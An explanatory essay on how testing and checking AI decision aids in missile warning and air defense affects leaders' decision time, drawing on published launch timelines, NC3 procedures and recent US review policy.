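# AI review delays and decision time in nuclear and conventional deterrence

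## Deterrence, attack warning and the place of AI in them

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing a potential attacker that it would lose more than it gained. Among nuclear-armed states, it depends heavily on warning. Satellites and radars monitor continuously for missile launches, and the people who interpret their data may have only minutes to decide whether an attack has begun and how to respond. Armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to this work and to conventional air and missile defense. Governments also want engineers to test the new software before it enters service and operators to check its output during an alarm. Both take time, and it is not obvious whether requiring them leaves a state with less time to respond to an attack or more.

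### Retaliation, denial and striking first

A state can deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Cortino and Murphy, in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe nuclear deterrence as ensuring that any aggressor faces "an unacceptable retaliatory cost". A government that could destroy a rival's cities does not attack because the rival's missiles that survived would destroy its own cities.

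A state can also deter by denial, convincing the attacker that the attack would fail. If a city has enough Patriot interceptors around it to shoot down most incoming missiles, an attacker has little reason to fire at it. Interceptors are expensive, though, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes a "perpetual shortage" of them that forces operators to decide quickly where to use each one. Denial is weak against a large nuclear arsenal, since even a few warheads getting through would be a catastrophe. Nuclear deterrence therefore relies mainly on retaliation, while conventional deterrence uses both.

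The threat to retaliate depends on the forces that would carry it out, and an enemy may try to destroy them first. A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used its own nuclear weapons, usually meant to destroy many of them. The first Single Integrated Operational Plan, a US plan for nuclear war that President Eisenhower approved in 1960, included a preemptive option against the most threatening Soviet targets, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records. A second strike is retaliation with the forces that survive a first strike. For example, a missile submarine that is at sea when the enemy hits its home port can still retaliate.

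Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the absence of an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. If two rivals each keep their missiles on submarines that the other cannot find, neither can disarm the other, and neither loses much by waiting a day. But if the same missiles are at a few unprotected sites whose locations everyone knows, each side has a reason to fire before it loses them, and a reason to fear that the other is thinking the same thing.

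Shanahan, a retired US general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that software able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably would reduce states' confidence in their ability to launch a second strike and strengthen the case for preemption. How rushed a leader feels therefore depends partly on what the other side's software can find, even when the leader has good attack warning.

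### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures through which a state warns and commands its nuclear forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an estimate of 250 separate systems in the United States' NC3. Other states organize their NC3 differently and disclose less about it, so the American version is the easiest to follow.

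Attack warning begins when satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rising missile's exhaust. Ground radars can then track the missile itself. A U.S. Senate report on the warning system, which draws on a 1980 audit, described a two-step process of identifying a launch and then assessing the threat to North America. Because the two kinds of sensor work on different physical principles, a fault that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause the same false reading in the other.

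Software does much of the early detection and tracking, but operators still have to interpret the result, as Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, an article for the US Space Force's procurement arm, Sodders (2023) reports that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one, or only about five real events a month. Nearly all the false ones go no further than the operator. A false track is an object or flicker that resembles a missile in sensor data. It becomes a false alarm, a report of an attack that is not happening, only if people or machines pass it up the chain.

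Data that passes screening goes to a command center. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* describes the 1980s procedure. Launch data went automatically to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in its bunker under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. NORAD's command director then contacted the sensor sites to establish whether the launch was a valid threat. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's command center opened a conference call with NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The NORAD director told everyone on the call whether the missile threatened North America. The staff did this routinely for foreign launches, nearly all of which posed no threat.

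If the threat looked real, the President would join to hear the assessment and the available responses. Only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's command center turns such an order into a coded emergency action message for the bombers, submarines and missile crews. Its backups, in case an attack destroys it, include an alternate command center and an airborne one (Blair, 2019, *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*).

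Two officers in an underground capsule are at the end of the chain. According to the National Park Service, which preserves a Cold War launch center, they would have heard the coded message over a speaker, verified that it was authentic, unlocked a small red safe and taken out two launch keys. They could authenticate the order, but they had no satellite data and no way of judging whether the attack that prompted it was real. Someone earlier in the chain therefore has to catch a mistaken warning, whether the operators, the command director, the people on the conference call or a President who doubts what they report.

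### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

A President who is warned of a nuclear attack can launch on warning or ride out the attack. Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Riding out an attack means waiting until it has landed to decide whether to retaliate with the surviving forces. Launch on warning lets a state use silo-based missiles that the attack would otherwise destroy. However, the state may fire at an enemy that has not fired, and a missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled.

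Eisenhower made use of that difference in 1958, when, according to the National Security Archive, he approved a system called Positive Control to help the bomber force escape a surprise missile attack. The bombers could take off early and would go on to their targets only if a further order reached them. Missiles cannot be launched and then held back in this way, which is why specialists have disagreed for decades about launching them on warning. The National Security Archive's collection on the insiders' debate (2019) includes the views of the physicist Richard Garwin, who thought that launch on warning could strengthen deterrence, and Fred Iklé, later a Reagan administration official, who condemned it in the *Washington Post*.

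A state can have the option to launch on warning without having a policy of doing so. The option requires missiles ready to fire within minutes, sensors that report in time, links that carry the order, and practice in using them. A policy is a decision made in advance to respond this way. Outsiders can see much of the equipment and practice but very little of the decision. The critics of the early 1980s were reacting to hints that launch on warning had become embedded in Pentagon policy. The Minuteman missiles stayed on high alert after the Cold War, which shows that the option remained but not whether using it was policy.

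Whether a leader has only the option to launch on warning or a policy of doing so affects how much time there is to decide. A leader with only the option can let the moment for launching the silo missiles pass, accept their loss, and retaliate later from submarines. A leader bound by a policy, or one with no forces that would survive, has to decide on the warning alone. In practice, the option can work much like a policy, since officers who rehearse only early launch may have few alternatives to offer. Su and colleagues warn that a state worried about its second-strike capability, perhaps because a rival seems ahead in AI, may adopt launch on warning to keep its deterrent credible.

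### AI in attack warning as of late 2026

An AI decision aid here means machine-learning software that detects, classifies, combines or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. Machine-learning software derives its rules from examples, whereas older programs follow rules written by a programmer. Computers have long been used in nuclear warning, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation and AI in nuclear weapons systems back decades. The kind of software on offer has changed, and public descriptions of it often fail to distinguish systems in service from those that are under contract or only hoped for.

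The best candidate for a missile-warning system that already uses AI in service is FORGE, the Space Force's new ground system for processing data from missile-warning satellites. The 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted a major delivery of it for operational use on September 23, 2025. SciTec (2025), the company that developed the processing software, says it has "AI/ML [machine learning] throughout the stack" and detects more and stealthier threats sooner. In their own announcements, the Space Force's Space Operations Command and Space Systems Command claim gains in speed and accuracy but do not mention AI. The evidence here that American missile warning already uses machine learning therefore comes from a contractor's press release, which does not explain what the AI does at each stage.

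FORGE had also not yet taken over the most demanding job, supporting the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, whose round-the-clock mission the Space Force calls "no-fail". Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, written before that delivery, gave early 2027 as the date by which it would do so. FORGE already draws on several families of satellites, and its managers want to add ground radars so that operators can match a satellite detection with a radar track.

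More figures are available for filtering false tracks than for the other uses. The project Sodders described in 2023 analyzes dozens of features of each track, such as its speed and altitude, to sort real tracks from false ones. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, it cut the false ones by 80 percent and discarded no real events. At 6,500 events a month, that reduction would leave operators with about 43 a day to review instead of 217.

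The other half of the result, that no real events were missed, is harder to interpret. If real events were as rare in the trial as they are in operations, the 100,000 tracks would have included only about 83 of them. Missing none of 83 is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent. The trial may have included more than 83 real launches. Even so, most past launches were tests, space launches or missiles fired in regional wars, and a nuclear attack designed to confuse the sensors might not resemble any of them.

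The Space Force expected to accept the filter in early 2025. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, reported that Northrop Grumman's algorithms, with the same 80 percent reduction, would enter operational use that year. Both were forecasts and don't show that operators rely on the filter today.

Contracts and calls for bids are further from use. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) invited companies to propose, by September 24, 2026, software that would combine satellite imagery, radar, video and intelligence reports into alerts within seconds. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants each alert to include a confidence score, the reasoning and the origin of the data, which would help a person check it. It also wants the alerts to work with an analyst who must act before anything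 follows, with a human who supervises and can step in, and in automated workflows, where there may be nobody to check them.

Other software aims to give warning before anything is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, an article hostile to the idea, reports that the firm Rhombus Power won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decision making. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 proved accurate. That 78 percent accuracy rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were, because a prediction that a quiet missile base will stay quiet the next day is nearly always right.

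Using AI to detect sensor faults is still a proposal. Agahi suggests that AI could check warnings, rather than produce them, by examining sensor readings for patterns that point to broken equipment and by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles.

Senior officers also have plans for AI in the later stages of the chain. Trevithick (2025), in *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal*, reports an Air Force general's hope that AI will find the fastest secure route for a message from the national leadership to the forces. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which directs the nuclear forces, wanted AI for staff work. If the President asked how to carry out a particular course of action, the general wanted to come back with options in a couple of minutes rather than a couple of hours. Both officers would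 keep a human in the loop.

Whether any of this puts AI "in" NC3 depends on how one defines NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. Yet the US government's 2022 nuclear policy review, quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024), includes detection and warning among the functions of NC3. By that definition, FORGE is already a counterexample to Shanahan's statement, if SciTec's description is right. Whichever definition one uses, Shanahan's larger worry still applies, which is that AI in neighboring intelligence systems may shape what leaders believe about an attack without their knowing it.

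Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. When *War on the Rocks* asked them in June 2026 how far this use of AI had come, they judged that at the Defense Department it was "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, though some nuclear work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of NC3 (Scharre and Depp 2026). Their judgment fits the public record, in which the nuclear uses are mostly forecasts, bids and speeches.

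There is still time to decide how people will check these aids. An operator who stops to ask why the software dropped a track, or a command director who calls a radar site to confirm an alert, uses up some of the time a leader has to act. But the call might also show that there is nothing to act on. When does a review leave the decision-maker with less time, and when does it leave more?

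## How much time there is to decide, and what uses it up

A nuclear missile fired from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that time, according to the Congressional Research Service. A President would have only part of that time to decide, because much of the half hour is spent detecting the missile, identifying it, reaching the President and carrying out the order.

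### Flight time, warning time, decision time and the length of a crisis

Flight time is the time from a missile's launch to its impact. Warning time is the part of the flight that remains once the defender has detected the missile, and it can change while flight time stays the same. According to Ford's *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (2010), early-warning satellites in the 1970s added about 15 minutes to the warning the United States could expect of a Soviet missile attack. The missiles were no slower than before, but satellites could detect them at launch, while radar could detect them only after they rose above its horizon.

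Flight time and warning time can differ widely, as they do for cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets carrying a warhead. A typical one flies at about the speed of an airliner and takes roughly an hour to cover 500 miles, several times as long as a ballistic missile. Yet Blair expects that stealthy Russian cruise missiles launched off the American coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets, leaving no warning time.

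Decision time runs from when a leader receives a usable assessment to the last moment the leader can give an order that meets the response deadline. The response deadline is the last moment at which an order would still have its intended effect, given where the forces are and how vulnerable they are. For silo-based missiles under attack, the order has to go out some minutes before the enemy warheads arrive. A satellite report of a heat source over Siberia is not yet usable and does not start the decision time, because a President can do very little with it until someone says whether it is a missile and where it is going.

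Ford, a former US nonproliferation official, distinguishes tactical warning (that an attack may already be on its way) from strategic warning (that war may be coming). A political crisis may last days or weeks, but a government with two weeks of strategic warning can still have only ten minutes to decide when an alarm sounds. A measure that lengthens one of these periods can shorten the other. If two rivals both made their missiles slower to launch, so that neither could fire on a false alarm, their leaders would gain minutes during an alarm. But Ford reports the worry that each side would then hurry to make its missiles ready again early in a crisis, for fear of being caught unprepared. That could leave leaders with days less for diplomacy.

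In 2018, Congress asked for a study of the President's decision time, which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, carried out. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019) distinguishes situations that leave a limited number of minutes from those that leave hours or a few days. A President responding to a nuclear strike that has already landed may have hours or days. A two-minute check hardly matters in that case, but it matters a great deal while missiles are in the air.

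### The time budget

For an attack by missile, decision time can be estimated with a subtraction:

D = L − (s + a + r + b + x)

Here L is the time from the enemy's launch to impact. The sensors take s to detect the launch, and the warning staff take a to assess whether it is real and what it threatens. The review delay, r, is the time added by checking an AI decision aid or one of its outputs. It takes b to reach the leader and explain the attack and the possible responses, and x to transmit and execute the order. The decision time, D, is what remains.

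The most detailed public attempt to estimate these terms for the American system is Marsh (1985), *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis by a US Navy lieutenant. Marsh divided the work of the warning system into intervals and estimated each. She put the flight time of an intercontinental missile at 25 to 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched missile at about 9 to 12, and used 30 and 12 in her calculations.

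In Marsh's timeline, the satellite system flags a possible launch within 30 seconds and needs another 90 seconds to report the missile's origin and direction. Computers take 30 seconds to classify it as a threat or not. It then takes three to seven minutes for a ground radar to detect the missile as well. By her account, radars detect submarine-launched missiles two to five minutes after launch and intercontinental ones within ten. Once the radar has reported, the NORAD commander needs about 30 seconds to declare high or low confidence that the attack is real.

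The conference calls take place during these minutes. Marsh allowed one or two minutes for the duty officers if they readily agree, about one for the senior commanders, and about one for the call that brings in the President. Nobody had ever made the call to the President when she wrote. She estimated that transmitting the order and launching the missiles would take at least three minutes, but thought six minutes was more realistic, to allow for the "shock, confusion, dismay, denial" of people who receive a real launch order.

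This leaves the President 20.5 minutes against intercontinental missiles if the radar confirms the attack quickly and 17.5 if it is slow. If the launch takes six minutes rather than three, the figures fall to 17.5 and 14.5. (Marsh prints 13.5 for the last, which seems to be a subtraction error.) Against submarine missiles, the President has 2.5 minutes at best, and none if the radar is slow or the launch takes six minutes.

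Waiting for the radar is itself a check, and the United States accepted that delay long before anyone proposed checking an AI. A President who didn't wait would have 20.5 minutes to decide, three more than one who waited for a slow radar, but would have only a low-confidence assessment. Marsh thought that any President would be reluctant to retaliate on that basis. The President might therefore use the extra three minutes to wait for the radar anyway.

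### Why the estimates differ

Blair's timeline, published 34 years after Marsh's, allows much less time. A satellite detects the launch after one minute, and the warning teams must give their first statement of confidence by the fourth. Notifying the President and getting advisers on the line can take until the ninth minute, and the briefing lasts about one more. The President then deliberates until the seventeenth minute. Authenticating the President, sending the order, unlocking the missiles and firing them in a five-minute salvo take until the twenty-seventh, when the first Russian warheads may arrive. In the budget, L is 27, s is 1, a is 3, b is 6 and x is 10, which leaves seven minutes. If the warheads took 30 minutes to arrive, ten minutes would be left.

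The radars in Blair's timeline report between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, while the President is already deliberating. So the President might be close to a decision before radar, the second kind of sensor, confirms an attack.

Most other estimates are similar or lower. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts think the President would have less than ten minutes to decide. Ford estimates perhaps ten of the about 20 minutes that remain after NORAD's briefing, but he takes his figures from an earlier book by Blair, so his estimate does not independently confirm Blair's. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best.

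All of these estimates assume a missile flight of about half an hour. Marsh gives the President 20 minutes to decide and Lewis gives two or three, mainly because they differ on how long people will take to act. Marsh assumes the President is on the line almost at once and the missiles are launched three to six minutes after the order. Blair allows up to five minutes to reach the President and the advisers, and ten from the decision to the end of the salvo. Estimates of the launch process also differ. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, put it at two minutes for land-based missiles, while Ford allows five to ten for transmission and launch together. Any single figure for decision time is rough, because crews have rehearsed these steps but never carried them out on a real order, and no President has had to decide with missiles on the way.

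Detection is the exception because it already takes so little time that better software could not save much. Marsh allowed two minutes for it and Blair one. China's newer system seems to be about as fast. Its satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and have an alert at a command center within three to four minutes, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025).

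### A worked example

The following table uses round numbers to illustrate how the time budget works. They are not a forecast of how a real alarm would go. The first column shows an attack by long-range missiles, and the second shows an attack from a submarine close to the coast, in which everyone hurries.

| Minutes | Long-range missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact (L) | 27 | 10 |
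| Detection (s) | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment (a) | 3 | 2 |
| Briefing (b) | 3 | 2 |
| Transmission and execution (x) | 5 | 3 |
| **Decision time with no review** | **15** | **2** |
| With a two-minute output check | 13 | 0 |
| With an AI aid that saves one minute, unchecked | 16 | 3 |
| With the same aid and the two-minute check | 14 | 1 |

In an output check, a person verifies one particular AI output during an alarm or crisis. The check takes two minutes in both cases here. That is about an eighth of the leader's decision time against the long-range missile, which seems reasonable for catching a mistake, but all of it against the submarine missile. Blair's slower briefing and launch would bring the long-range case closer to the submarine case, since the same check would cut the decision time from seven minutes to five.

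The last two rows add an AI aid that shortens the assessment by one minute. The leader gains that minute if there is no check, but with the check has a minute less to decide than with no AI. On time alone, a checked aid is worth having only if it saves more time than the check takes. This comparison leaves out whether the assessment is any better, which may matter more than a minute either way.

Marsh points out that the steps overlap, whereas the subtraction treats each step as starting when the last one ends. Suppose the staff will wait five minutes for a radar report anyway. If an analyst spends two of those minutes checking what the AI made of the satellite data, the check adds no delay and r is zero. Likewise, an AI aid that processes the satellite data a minute sooner saves no time, because the staff are still waiting for the radar. The leader gets the assessment when the longest chain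 of dependent steps is finished, so a delay or a saving counts only if it falls on that chain.

### Shorter flights and lower ones

A missile's flight can be shorter than ten minutes. Marsh gave a range of 4 to 15 minutes for Soviet submarine missiles aimed at American bomber bases and command centers, depending on tactics and firing position. A submarine can also fire on a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that keeps the missile below a radar's view for longer. The radar then detects the missile later, which lengthens the assessment when the leader has the least time to spare.

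Missiles fired between neighbors have less distance to cover. Islamabad and New Delhi, for example, are a little under 700 kilometers apart. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path takes √(2R/g) to cover a range R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 700 kilometers, that is roughly six minutes, and the powered ascent might add another. In the submarine column above, detection, assessment, briefing and launch take eight minutes, without counting any time for the leader to think. If India and Pakistan needed as long, neither could make a considered decision before impact, with or without an AI check. Their leaders would have to act without a usable assessment or decide after the missile had landed.

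Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way. Ballistic missiles also exceed that speed, so a hypersonic weapon does not necessarily arrive sooner. Marsh gives an intercontinental missile about 7 kilometers per second by the end of its powered ascent, or some 20 times the speed of sound. At five times the speed of sound, a weapon would need about 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometers, while a ballistic missile would need seven or eight by the formula above, plus the time for its ascent. Faster hypersonic weapons would take roughly as long as the ballistic missile.

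They mainly affect warning. A hypersonic glider spends most of its flight far lower than a ballistic warhead, so ground radar detects it later, as it does a missile on a depressed trajectory. The glider can also turn, so the staff may be unsure of its target until near the end of its flight. In the budget, L stays about the same and a grows. Satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider, so the leader might get the first report on time and then wait much longer to learn what it means.

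### When the deadline is later than impact

So far L has ended at impact, which is right for missiles the attack would destroy in their silos but wrong for a submarine the enemy cannot find. Even in Blair's timeline, where the President orders retaliation before any warhead lands, American submarines begin firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after warheads have exploded in the United States. US-based bombers begin their attacks after eight to twelve hours. The President could therefore decide to delay the response, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

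For these forces, a later response deadline has to replace L. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the submarines and the links to them would last at least six hours, so that 360 minutes takes the place of L. Brown and Lewis give 12 minutes for the submarine launch process. With one minute for detection, three for assessment and three for briefing, the President has 341 minutes to decide. A two-minute check reduces that to 339.

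Waiting would also help the President learn whether an attack is real. If the warning staff expected impact in ten minutes and fifteen have passed without an explosion, there was probably no launch, as Marsh observes. No check of a computer's output could be as conclusive. But if the attack were real, the country would suffer it before the President could be sure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* makes both points about striking back later with the remaining forces.

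A country with submarines gets the later deadline only if someone with the authority to order retaliation survives, along with the links that carry the order. According to Ford, Blair argued that this was the real weakness of both superpowers. They had spent heavily on weapons that could survive a first strike, but a large attack would have wrecked the communications needed to direct them. If Blair is right, the deadline for a submarine hidden in mid-ocean may come soon after the warheads land, and could even come before the silos are hit. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time. A missile fired at Washington from a nearby submarine might arrive well before the ones aimed at the silos. This is why American NC3 systems must, as the Congressional Research Service puts it, operate "during and after an attack."

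The deadline also depends on what the order is meant to achieve. A President who wants only to ensure that the attacker suffers terribly can wait until after impact and retaliate with submarines. One who wants to hit a long list of military targets may also need the silo missiles, which would have to be launched before impact, however many submarines are at sea. According to Ford, Blair believed that American war plans pushed Presidents toward the second position because they required hitting more Soviet targets than the surviving weapons could cover.

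Chambers and colleagues describe two other reasons for using nuclear weapons promptly: to restore deterrence after an enemy nuclear strike and to destroy enemy nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Neither deadline depends on when a missile would hit an American silo. If an enemy is preparing mobile launchers for a second round of strikes, the deadline comes when the launchers move or fire, which might be in twenty minutes or the next day. Chambers and colleagues judged the US nuclear posture "highly survivable" and recommended keeping the ability to launch promptly while making the forces and their command system even more survivable. A government can gain time to decide by changing its forces so that the deadline comes later, as well as by speeding up the steps that come before it.

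### How much faster processing can recover

Most of the AI now on offer is meant to speed up the steps. Marsh argued for this in 1985, writing that "shorter processing times buy more decision time." In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit sought bids for the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine, software that combines data. It must show results within five seconds of data arriving, and preferably within two. The unit will favor software that stays under two seconds even during bursts of about five gigabytes per minute, which is sensible because a large attack would produce a lot of data at once.

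Those times run from when data reach the software to when a result appears on a screen or is ready for a query, so they don't include the time an operator takes to read it. Going from five seconds to two saves three seconds, or about a third of one percent of the 15 minutes in the long-range example. The total time the software would save depends on how long today's tools take, and the solicitation has no figure for that. If they took a minute, a five-second system would save 55 seconds, close to the one minute in the table.

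An AI that made assessment instantaneous would save a quarter of the time used by the steps before and after the decision in both the long-range example (three of 12 minutes) and the submarine example (two of eight). In Blair's timeline it would save three minutes out of 20. The actual savings would be smaller, because part of an assessment is waiting for the missile to climb into a radar's view, which software cannot speed up.

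Most of the remaining time goes to people talking to one another or carrying out orders. Blair's timeline allows five minutes for notifying the President and assembling the advisers, which is longer than the entire first assessment. He adds that some advisers have failed to join the call in time during real events and exercises, a problem that a two-second display would not solve.

AI could save far more time by shortening officers' discussions than faster processing alone is likely to save. Marsh describes how a satellite and a radar can place the same launch in different spots, so that the system shows two missiles instead of one, and how debris can make four or five missiles look like 30. Officers then have to sort out the confusion by telephone. Software that merged the reports correctly could make that discussion unnecessary and save a minute or two. Chambers and colleagues hoped for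 something similar from better tools for presenting information to the President, though they wanted these to complement voice conferences rather than replace them.

But the people on the call have to believe the merged picture. The confidence score, reasoning and data sources attached to each alert could help persuade them, but take time to read. Suppose the screen shows a single missile with 70 percent confidence, two seconds after the data arrive. The command director may well spend the next two minutes on the phone to the radar site, asking whether the detection could be false.

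## Which reviews cost minutes and which cost months

When a command director telephones a radar site about an AI alert, the call is an output check. It leaves the leader less time to decide unless something else is already holding up the assessment. Most review of military AI happens long before any alarm. Engineers may have spent a year testing the software that produced the alert as part of a fielding review. Officials may also have set a standing rule years earlier that nobody can act on such an alert until a second sensor confirms it.

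| | Fielding review | Standing rule | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Engineers, test offices, lawyers, senior officials | Heads of government, legislatures, commanders | Operators, command staff, the leader |
| What it examines | One version of an aid, before it enters service | What people may do on any AI output alone | One output, during an alarm or crisis |
| How long it takes | Months or years | Months or years to agree | Seconds to hours |
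| Time used during an attack | None | Only the time of any step it requires | All of it, unless the staff are waiting for something else |

A standing rule can add no delay or a lot of it. A rule requiring a human decision adds none if a person was going to make the decision anyway, but a rule requiring radar confirmation adds however long the radar takes, which Marsh put at three to seven minutes.

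### Directive 3000.09 and the aids it leaves out

The best-known American fielding review is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the directive in 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, signed a revision that took effect on January 25, 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

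That version still appears to be in force, though an update should have replaced it by now. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days from June 5 to issue an update and told it to review the directive every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July, and no public announcement seems to have followed. The department has to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public.

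According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2023 version requires testers to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again.

Weapons with enough autonomy also need two rounds of senior approval, one before development begins and one before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals for urgent military need, but the fiscal 2026 defense law requires the department to notify Congress of every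 waiver.

Most decision aids need none of this, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. FORGE, the Space Force's ground system for missile-warning data, cannot fire anything, so by the directive's wording it does not need the review, even if a President relies heavily on what it shows. Targeting software built into an air-defense battery is more likely to need the review because it is part of a weapon.

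CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes broadening the definition of a weapon system so that the kill chain itself, the steps from finding a target to striking it, would count as one. Software that combined sensor data to direct a strike could then face the same tests and approvals as the missile. It is less clear that missile-warning software would, since its output goes to people who may decide not to strike.

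Other rules do apply to decision aids. NSPM-11 requires testing and evaluation of AI throughout the national security agencies and gave them 120 days to submit standard methods. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports on a Defense Department instruction that took effect on September 8, 2026. Under it, developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Neither rule requires the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve a warning aid before operators start using it.

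There is little public data on how long such reviews take. The Space Force's filter for false missile tracks was in development in 2023 and due for acceptance in early 2025, but much of that time would have gone into building it. Whether a review takes six months or two years, it delays any improvement from the aid, but a leader who faces an alarm in the meantime still has as much time to decide as before anyone proposed the aid.

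### Fail-safe reviews

Testing one aid at a time can miss problems that arise between systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), by Isabelle Williams, calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of a state's nuclear and related systems, intended to minimize the chance of accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

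Williams points out that debate has centered on command and control, while AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. A warning aid and an intelligence aid could each pass their own tests yet depend on images from the same satellite. If the satellite malfunctioned, both might report an attack, and a command director could mistake the reports for independent confirmations. The testers of each aid would have had no reason to examine the other. A reviewer who traced all the data to its sources could find the shared satellite in peacetime, without using any of a leader's decision time.

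According to Williams, earlier safety reviews may have rested on assumptions that no longer hold, including that systems behave largely as designed and that people can adequately test them. If developers update an AI aid every month, it would go through 60 versions between reviews held five years apart. A fail-safe review would therefore need to cover how the state approves updates as well as the version in use. It could also cover whether the whole process has become so fast that people have to rely on the AI to keep up, which is outside the scope of an ordinary software test.

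### What the United States has sped up since 2025

President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025. NSPM-11, which applies to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, also rescinded National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. It directed agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adopt the most advanced commercial models faster.

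Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) fairly describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. But the memorandum still requires testing and holds commanders accountable for how they use AI, so it does not abolish fielding reviews.

The most specific cuts to reviews concern counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on September 28, 2026. The services may no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Officials can grant interim approvals when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

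The Department of War aims to cut the time it takes to get permission to operate tested systems "from months to days or weeks," according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the official release. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

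The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. This makes sense for a base that drones fly over every week, because there is a good chance it will need a defense in any given month. It would be a poor guide for nuclear warning, because a nuclear attack in any given month is very unlikely and an error in the aid could do far more harm than a few months without it.

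Hegseth has applied the same approach to drones themselves. Two days after signing the memo, he created Project Agincourt to prepare a new military command for autonomous warfare. Its staff will develop a procurement process that emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

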